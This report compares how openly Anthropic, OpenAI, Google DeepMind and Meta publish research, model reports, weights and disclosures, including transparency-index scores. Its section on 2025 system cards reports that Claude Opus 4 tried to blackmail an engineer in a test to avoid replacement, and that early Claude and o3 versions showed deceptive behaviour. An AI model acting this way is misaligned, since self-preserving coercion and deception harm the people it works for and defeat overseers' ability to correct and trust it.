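# How much Anthropic publishes, compared with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

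## What Anthropic decided to publish and to withhold, 2021 to 2023

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of language models. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. This report compares Anthropic with three of its main rivals: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. All four companies withhold some research that outsiders would like to see.

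### Four kinds of openness

Any comparison of how open these companies are has to specify what they are open about. The oldest form of openness is the research paper, in which a company's scientists describe a method or finding that any reader can use. The paper's subject matters a lot. Capabilities research makes AI systems better or cheaper at tasks in general. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended, and tests whether they do. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, usually counts as safety research.

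Companies also publish documents about particular models, usually a system card (or model card) in which the developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A system card can contain a hundred pages about risks and still omit the training details: the model's data, computing power, size, architecture and training methods.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the training data and code stay secret.

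A company can also let outside inspectors test its models, sometimes with access the public never gets. Anthropic says the organisations it has worked with on such testing include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation group METR. A company may be fairly open with its inspectors while telling the public very little, or release its weights without disclosing anything about its data.

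### The rule in "Core views on AI safety"

Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is the fullest early account of what the company publishes and why. It sorts the company's research into three categories. The first is capabilities work, defined above. The second, "alignment capabilities", covers new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. The third, "alignment science", covers research into whether models really are aligned, meaning that they behave as people intend, and how far the training methods can be trusted.

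Anthropic stated a rule about publication only for capabilities work. It wrote, "We generally don't publish this kind of work," and explained that it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but the company named none. For the other two categories, it said only that it had released a steady stream of safety research.

Soon afterwards, one of the company's researchers gave a partial explanation in reply to a reader. The researcher said that Anthropic treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration. It sends hard cases to a formal review for information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, for example because it helps someone cause harm. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what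 the company regards as safe to publish. Withholding those details is consistent with the policy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the company applies its own test.

Anthropic classes efficiency work as capabilities research, so under its rule it would normally withhold a method for training the same model with half the computing power. It classes Constitutional AI, which it published in December 2022, as alignment capabilities research. In that method, developers write a set of principles and train the model to follow them, with feedback from an AI system replacing much of the feedback from people. Anthropic also publishes alignment science, which includes interpretability papers, such as one that traces how a small language model picks up a pattern from earlier in its prompt.

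Some of the safety research that Anthropic publishes may also speed up AI progress. Anthropic treats Constitutional AI as safety work fit to publish, but earlier in the same essay, when explaining why AI progress might become very swift, it cites the method as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research, because it reduces the need for human feedback. Interpretability research has also informed work on capabilities. In 2023 Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, published Hyena, a model design meant to handle much longer texts with far less computation. Its inventors credited interpretability research and cited several results that Anthropic's team had contributed to.

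### The argument for withholding

Anthropic states the reason for its rule in half a sentence, but the rest of the essay holds enough to reconstruct the argument.

If Anthropic publishes a method that halves the cost of training, every competent rival can adopt it and train a stronger model on the same budget. Each rival also sees the others getting stronger, which gives it a reason to move faster or take less care. Anthropic warned that such races could end with companies or countries deploying untrustworthy AI systems. Safety research gains little from cheaper training, because Anthropic expects that researchers will have to find and fix safety problems through repeated trials on real models, and that they can't plan much of this work in advance. Stronger models would therefore arrive after fewer rounds of trials. Publishing a safety method should have the opposite effect, since rivals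 who copy it make their models safer without making them much stronger.

OpenAI set a partial precedent in February 2019, when Amodei worked there. It announced its GPT-2 model but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, and released one about 8% of the size, according to *ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of the later chatbot. OpenAI worried about what people might do with one model, while Anthropic's rule concerns the pace of the whole field. That makes the rule harder to test, because nobody can point to the harm that a particular unpublished paper would have done.

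The argument relies on some premises that Anthropic did not defend. One is that rivals would not soon find the method themselves. If they would have found it within three months anyway, publishing gives them that one method at most three months sooner. Another is that unpublished methods stay secret, but staff change employers, and a rival who learns only that something works knows where to look.

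This argument is a reason for Anthropic to stop sharing capabilities advances, not to stop making them. Anthropic defends making them on separate grounds. It argues that a safety-minded laboratory has to build large models because some dangers may appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them. The publication rule will do little to reassure anyone who rejects that defence.

### The first Claude

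Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a product before it stated the rule publicly. According to the essay, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

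The reasoning seems to be that a release does harm by showing rivals what is possible, and does less harm if someone else has already shown them. But the sentence still describes a gap, though a smaller one, and at least one reader took it to mean that Claude remained a little ahead of anything the public could use.

Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe and whether it wanted to start a race. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he again cited the danger of pushing other companies into launching models without proper checks. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he also said in the interview that the decision was "very commercially expensive". The six-month figure is hard to reconcile with the essay, since spring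 2022 to March 2023 is closer to a year. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Billy Perrigo writes that training ended in the summer, which reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it.

Amodei told Perrigo he suspected the delay "was the right thing to do", adding that it was "not totally clear-cut". A race began anyway, because one company's restraint could postpone it only until another company released something similar, which took a few months.

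### Objections

The rule is hard to apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. This makes the model better behaved, but also a much better product. People in AI safety have often argued over whether RLHF was really safety research, and Anthropic argues in the essay that it was. Constitutional AI and other later methods would not have been possible without RLHF, and better-behaved models can help with safety research. If safety work visibly makes models more valuable, other developers also have a reason to invest in it.

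That is a decent case that RLHF is useful for safety, but the worry behind the rule is about speed, and a method can help with safety while also speeding up the race. The appeal to commercial value is close to an admission of this, because rivals trying to compete will want a method that makes models more valuable. Anthropic has found the same value in its own methods. When Fortune (2023) asked what made Claude different, Amodei spoke of business customers who wanted a model that did nothing unpredictable, and named Constitutional AI as one of the big ideas behind it. In 2023 a reader of the essay drew the natural conclusion that if much of Claude's quality came from methods like these, a company nervous about releasing the model should perhaps be nervous about some of the papers too. The answer about case-by-case review was a reply to this reader.

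Papers may speed up AI development less than products do. By Perrigo's account, ChatGPT set off a frenzy of hype and investment that reshaped the technology industry, and it is hard to think of a paper from 2022 that did as much. Another reader of the essay ranked the options by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, showing it off, and selling it. On that scale Anthropic did fairly well in 2022 and much worse from March 2023, though its publication rule did not change.

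Amodei answers that a careful company that succeeds in the market can start a "race to the top". Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later issued similar policies, which is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's commitments. There is much less evidence that any of them slowed down. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes from April 2023, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the company had discussed neither its own incentives to accelerate nor its effect on other laboratories. He also asked why those laboratories would pay attention to the safety research it published, which matters because the benefit of publishing that research depends on whether they do.

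A company that cared only about money would also keep its best training methods secret, so Anthropic's secrecy doesn't show whether its motive is safety or profit. Perrigo reports that Anthropic's executives count "proprietary algorithms" among the things that will keep the company independent and at the frontier.

Anthropic's motives are easiest to judge where safety and commercial interest favored different decisions. The strongest evidence in the company's favor is its delay of Claude, which by Perrigo's estimate probably cost it billions of dollars. The publication of Constitutional AI is weaker evidence, because the paper gave rivals a useful method but also advertised Claude. On the other hand, Amodei would tell Perrigo only that Claude 3, released in March 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. Ordinary business caution probably explains that reticence better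 than fear of a race does, since a more exact figure would hardly have helped a rival train a model.

Critics accused Anthropic of misleading people after it released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable public system of its time. The accusation concerned what Amodei had said in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, had similarly understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research and release only second-best ones.

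Some employees have replied informally that holding back was a priority in those years but never an explicit commitment. Defenders have added that Claude 3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4 only narrowly on most tests. No official reply from the company has come to light. The essay partly supports the employees' account, because in it Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities and argued that safety researchers must not fall far behind the frontier. But investors who hear a reassurance from the chief executive do not usually check it against an essay, and if the policy changed between 2022 and 2024, Anthropic did not announce the change.

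### The rivals in 2023

OpenAI was at least as closed about its leading model, but more candid about its reasons. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published in the same month as Anthropic's essay, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer-style model, trained on a mix of public and licensed data and then refined with RLHF. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", whereas Anthropic had given only the safety reason for its own rule. OpenAI also published a system card with the model, and said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

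Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude, and OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, so outsiders had to guess. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated GPT-4's size from scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's performance improves with its size and training data. The estimate was about 17 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the model) under one set of assumptions and about 1.1 trillion under another. Such estimates were possible only because the scaling laws, which several of Anthropic's future founders had developed while at OpenAI, were public.

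Google came into 2023 with a tradition of open papers. The best-known, "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), described the transformer, the architecture that most large language models have used since. OpenAI used it to build its GPT models, and then a chatbot that Google had to catch up with. This is a strong example for Anthropic's argument, since a published method spread to a rival. But it also counts against that argument, because Anthropic's own models and safety research grew out of the same paper. Google DeepMind later put tighter limits on its papers.

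Meta was the most open with model weights. In July 2023 it released the weights of Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including most commercial users. It also published a long paper on how it had trained the models, but did not release the training data. By the logic of Anthropic's rule, releasing weights is a bigger step than publishing a method, because the recipient doesn't have to reproduce the model.

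Outside inspection was mostly promised rather than carried out. Anthropic said in the essay that it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety, and OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing.

### The rule since 2023

In July 2026 the essay was still on Anthropic's website with the rule unchanged, and no later statement is known to renew, amend or withdraw it. That month Anthropic also published Amodei's statement of the company's position on open-weight models, in which he did not mention the rule. What Anthropic publishes still fits its earlier division between work to publish and work to withhold. In December 2026 its *Research* page listed seven areas, including alignment (the largest, with 50 posts), economics and science, but none for capabilities or model training.

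The reason behind the rule is less convincing now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (October 2026) reviews the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. On his reading, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. A company in that position can still believe that publishing its methods would make the race worse, but it would also have strong commercial reasons to keep them secret.

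## Research papers and model reports under commercial pressure, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's publication rule restricts capabilities research but not safety research, and the company published a lot of safety research in 2024 and 2025. Its best-known interpretability results were still hard for others to check, because they came from models whose internals nobody outside the company could examine.

### The features inside Claude 3 Sonnet

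In May 2024, eleven weeks after it released Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of the concepts inside that model. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and rewrites the list at every layer. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. The study's working hypothesis was that each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of all possible lists. The model can represent many more features than the list has numbers because only a few are active at any moment.

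To find the features, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate two-layer network that rebuilds the activations **x** from a small number of parts:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here F is the number of features, f_i(**x**) is the strength of feature i (zero if it is inactive), **d**_i is its direction and **b** is a constant. Training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

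$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so training pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but work out afterwards what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

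The team trained three autoencoders on Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers forced it to ten times its maximum strength, Sonnet started claiming to be the bridge. Another feature responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but did not respond to the same typo in an English sentence. Sonnet reported an error in correct code when the researchers turned this feature up, and continued as if faulty code had worked when they turned it down.

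The paper describes its limits carefully. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The team also found features for deception and power-seeking, but warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

Outsiders can copy the method from the equations and settings in the paper, but they can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic released neither Sonnet's weights nor the autoencoders. They also can't check the 65% figure or the labels on the deception features. For a day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. This demonstrated steering well but gave outsiders no way to examine any other feature.

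Templeton and colleagues also left out the model's size, removed the units from some plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). They explained that Sonnet was proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and referred readers to *Core views on AI safety*. Their explanation was more candid than the one in that essay, which gives only the safety reason.

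### Circuit tracing, on other companies' models

Knowing which features are active does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) presented a way to follow the steps in between. The method replaces part of each layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate that part using features a person can interpret. It then traces which features activated which others to produce one output, and draws the result as an "attribution graph".

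One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path led to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and those features fed a feature for "DAG".

The largest substitute built for a small test model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore added a correction for each prompt they studied. This makes the outputs match, but the two models may still compute them differently. To check, the researchers altered features inside the original model and found that the effects generally fit the graph, with some deviations. This check requires the model's weights, so only Anthropic can run it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model studied in the companion paper.

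Anthropic did help others use the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library in May, built by participants in its fellowship programme, and a website where anyone can make graphs without their own hardware. At launch the tools worked on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but Anthropic did not release a model of its own to use with them. The Gemma graphs relied on transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained.

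The release was still useful. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the website. Several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of its findings. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma first activated "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin", though it also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses such graphs to judge whether model-written code is correct, needed only one graphics processor to trace Gemma, though it skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

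Work on open models also exposed faults in the method. Other research suggests that models add numbers by representing them on a helix, but the graphs seem to miss this structure and show something like a lookup table instead. Lindsey and colleagues also admit that the behaviours found in the open models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku because the open models are small. Outsiders can therefore test whether circuit tracing works, but they can't check Anthropic's more striking claims about Claude.

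### The rivals' interpretability tools

Google DeepMind released more for interpretability researchers to use than Anthropic did. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provided more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, whose weights were already public. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter model. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended this to every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind called it the largest open release of such tools by an AI laboratory. Because the models and autoencoders are both public, researchers can rerun every step, from running the model to extracting features and steering with them.

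However, Gemma is separate from Google's flagship, Gemini, which remains as closed to this kind of study as Claude. Google DeepMind's team also says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders, which may have made them easier to give away.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) appeared two weeks after the Sonnet study and described 16 million features in GPT-4. OpenAI released a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a tiny, older model whose weights were public, but for GPT-4 it offered only a viewer for browsing the features. It also reported that passing GPT-4's activations through the autoencoder reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

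In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, as few as one in a thousand weights are nonzero. The circuits for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. OpenAI released these models with their circuits, but the researchers expect that models of this type will probably never reach the frontier. OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025, its first since GPT-2 according to Fortune (2025), are more useful to outsiders who want something closer to a commercial product.

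Meta's main contribution was Llama, on which other people can run any tools they like. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies that had never released the weights of a language model, so its interpretability papers required the most trust from readers.

### The reports that came with the 2025 models

Between March and May 2025, all four companies released flagship models, each with some kind of report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table lists the first public version, which Google labeled "experimental" and later "preview".

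| Model | Public release | First report | Length | Outside testers named | Training details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Three weeks later | 6 pages | None in the first card | Very general |
| Llama 4 | 5 April | Same day | Short web page | None | Size, amount of data, computing time |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April | Same day | About 30 pages | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | General types of data |
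| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May | Same day | 120 pages | Apollo Research, UK and US government institutes | General types of data |

Anthropic's report was by far the longest. *System Card* (2025) covers misuse, dangerous capabilities and cheating on tasks, and for the first time includes a detailed assessment of the model's alignment and an assessment of its possible welfare. It also explains why Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *System Card*, noted that Anthropic's card was nearly three times as long as the one for its previous model.

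The card contains findings that a marketing department would have cut, which is better evidence of openness than its length. In a contrived test, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deception in an early version that it advised against releasing that version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You* (2025), praised Anthropic for reporting such behaviour "unlike everyone else". That is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose o3 card also included evidence from Apollo of deceptive behaviour.

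The Claude card gives much less detail about training. It lists the kinds of data Anthropic used: public web pages up to March 2025, private data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Willison called this description vague, as he had expected. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, still awarded the point for explaining how the company acquires data. The card gives no figures for the model's size or computing power.

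Meta, by contrast, disclosed more about how it built Llama 4 than about the risks. The smaller model, Scout, had 109 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 40 trillion tokens, while the larger, Maverick, had 400 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 22 trillion. AI safety researchers criticised Meta's thin discussion of risk. A single ranking of the four documents would hide the fact that Meta's was more useful than Anthropic's for building a model but less useful for understanding what a model might do.

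Google's delay caused the largest dispute. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations had taken part in testing. The lawmakers complained that Google had released the model without a card, that the card it eventually published contained no real detail about outside tests, and that the company would not confirm whether government bodies had been involved. A longer report had appeared in late June.

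Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. The reply came five months after the model became available. It answered the question about the institute but not the complaint about timing, which depends on whether a preview counts as a release. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. Their definition is better because a preview exposes people to the same model, whatever the company calls it.

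OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a report. According to Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some force for dangerous capabilities, because if the stronger model cannot help much with a biological weapon, the weaker one probably cannot either. It is less convincing for misbehaviour, because less capable models do not reliably misbehave less. Two outside groups, one led by the researcher Owain Evans, soon found signs that GPT-4.1 was less well aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI had also not yet released o3 and o4-mini, which came out two days after GPT-4.1.

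### Papers that companies held back

Outsiders can see when a system card is late, but they rarely learn about a paper that a company decides not to publish, so most of the evidence comes from staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported accounts from seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The researchers described tougher vetting, a need to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper "for general use" now.

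Google DeepMind's response was consistent with nearly everything the researchers had described. The company said it remained committed to advancing research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) quotes the head of a Norwegian startup, who feared that DeepMind would no longer share projects like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That fear may be excessive, because DeepMind's six-month embargo covered generative AI. Even with the embargo, Google's policy on capabilities research was in one respect more open than Anthropic's, because it delayed publication, whereas Anthropic's rule is generally not to publish such work at all.

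Withholding unflattering results is more troubling. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the researchers, Google DeepMind held back work showing its own models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither kind of paper would teach a rival how to train a better model, so concern about speeding up an AI race cannot justify withholding it. Anthropic's publication of its blackmail result is evidence of a better practice, though nobody outside the company knows what it has left out.

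Similar complaints emerged at Meta and OpenAI later in the year. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta was subjecting papers from FAIR, its research laboratory, to extra review, and that this had annoyed some staff. In December WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after warning colleagues that his team was drifting towards advocacy. OpenAI said that the team did rigorous work and that its scope had grown.

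### Capability work that Anthropic published

The largest exception to Anthropic's own rule was the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and software, which it released in November 2024. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools could require a thousand separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google DeepMind said in April that it would support it too.

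Anthropic's engineers also publish practical advice on building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. A post from June 2025 explains how one Claude model can split a research question among several others that search in parallel, a technique that is not specific to Claude. In Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement did about 90% better than a single model but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

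Anthropic could reply that these are engineering and product standards, and that its rule concerns research into better models. That distinction is real, because nobody can learn how to train a model from the protocol. But a standard that makes every company's agents more useful can speed up the race by bringing customers and investment to the whole industry.

Commercial interest is a simpler explanation for the pattern. It gives Anthropic a reason to keep training methods secret, but a connector standard is worth more to the company if rivals use it too, because more tools will then work with Claude.

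### Disclosures that became legal duties

The companies published reports on their spring 2025 models voluntarily, or at most to keep promises that no court would enforce. Two laws then required part of this disclosure.

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, have a policy on copyright, and keep technical documentation that regulators can demand. For the most powerful models, they must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in the summer of 2025. Meta is still bound by the Act but refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went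 beyond the Act.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and how outside evaluators contributed to it. A model card published three weeks late, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was, would now probably break the law, because SB 53 generally treats a model as deployed once third parties can use it.

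A risk report from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a company's openness than one from 2025, unless it goes well beyond what the law requires. Companies can still mostly choose whether to publish training details. California's law does not require developers to reveal a model's size or computing power, and under the European Act they record those figures in documentation for regulators, which the public does not see.

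## How transparency indices scored the four companies, 2023 to mid-2026

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini. About a third of the index covers training details, which the law still mostly lets companies keep private. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a different kind of report card, the AI Safety Index. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, Google and Meta in the December 2025 FMTI and the July 2026 AI Safety Index, though its FMTI score was only 46 out of 100.

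### One hundred yes-or-no items

The FMTI team published the first two editions of its index in October 2023 and May 2024. The third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items. Of these, 34 cover how a company built its model, including the data, computing power, energy and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, such as its size, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use, from the number of users to the company's rules for them.

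Each item has a written standard, and a company gets one point for meeting it, with no partial credit. To earn the hardware point, for example, a company must state both the type and the number of chips that trained the model. Two researchers score every item separately, then settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025, their separate scores agreed 89% of the time. Each company can then contest its draft scores or disclose more before the team publishes the final scores and the reasons for them.

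Every item counts equally, so releasing a model's weights earns one point, the same as publishing its terms of use. No item covers safety research, so publishing interpretability papers does not raise a company's score.

Some research does raise scores indirectly. Anthropic earned two points from its Economic Index, a series of studies of what people use Claude for and where they live. Its older papers included its instructions to the workers who rate a model's answers, but the FMTI team gave no credit for them because it was unclear whether they still applied to Claude 4.

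The index measures disclosure rather than good conduct. Anthropic has a "safe harbour" policy, a promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The promise excludes the testing of models, but Anthropic still got the point for the policy because it was clear about what the promise covers. A company with no such policy could have earned the same point by saying it had none.

### The fall of Meta and OpenAI

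| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |

The 2025 scores are for Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and Llama 4, so the evidence included Anthropic's long system card and Meta's short web page.

Six companies have appeared in all three editions: these four, Amazon and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. Among the six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. They fell partly because others improved, with AI21 Labs rising from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39. But Meta and OpenAI also disclosed less than they used to.

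Meta lost 8 points on how it built its model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on its use. One reason is that it had published a long paper on Llama 2 but no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes. The Llama 2 paper listed categories of harmful behaviour, such as helping with crime or giving unqualified medical advice, but Meta published no equivalent list for Llama 4. In 2024 it had also disclosed training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of computation, but not the number of chips. Meta kept one point for making Llama 4's weights free to download.

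Regardless of the scoring rules, OpenAI disclosed less about its computing supplier and its handling of misuse. It named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but declined to name one in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned the people responsible. The o3 system card gives much less detail on this.

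### Where Anthropic gains and loses points

Anthropic earned 26 of the 36 points for use and 17 of the 30 for the model, but only 3 of the 34 for how it built the model. It earned those three by describing the kinds of data it acquires, naming its web crawler and explaining how to block it, and telling users when their chats may be used in training. The table shows each company's points in the main areas.

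| Area | Items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Size and contents of the data | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Computing power and environmental cost | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Size, architecture and origins of the model | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
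| Data on how people use the model | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rules for users | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Anthropic did best on rules. It publishes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation, and the principles used in Constitutional AI. It also did well on risks and safeguards. Of the 13 companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM reported how well their safeguards worked. Google and Meta failed even the item on publishing risk tests at release.

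Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 items. Of the other 15, Anthropic alone met 13 and OpenAI alone met two. One of OpenAI's two is about bug bounties, rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic runs such a programme but does not publish its main terms. The other is about deleting user data. Anthropic says how soon it deletes a chat from its systems, but leaves unclear what happens if the chat is already in the training data. Wan and colleagues also say that OpenAI discloses significantly more about its models' effect on users' mental health, which the 100 items do not cover.

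The all-or-nothing scoring can look harsh. Anthropic named several outside organisations that had tested Claude Opus 4 before release, but lost the point because it did not disclose the terms they worked under. That requirement seems fair, since the terms determine whether a tester can publish unfavourable findings. According to the item-by-item record from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, Anthropic objected to the item on basic facts about the model. It had a better case there, since it had disclosed what kinds of input and output Claude handles but got no point because it withheld the size and architecture.

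Anthropic gave the same stock answer for 27 items, saying the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave only this business reason for its silence about training data, computing power and cost, whereas *Core views on AI safety* had cited only safety to defend the company's silence about capabilities research.

Anthropic gave the stock answer even for energy, carbon emissions and water, on which it disclosed nothing. A figure for carbon sounds harmless to publish, but the FMTI's sample answer shows how much it could reveal. That answer starts from an imaginary model's training computation and estimates the energy:

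$$\frac{5\times10^{25}\ \text{operations}}{3.74\times10^{21}\ \text{operations per MWh}}\approx 13{,}400\ \text{MWh}$$

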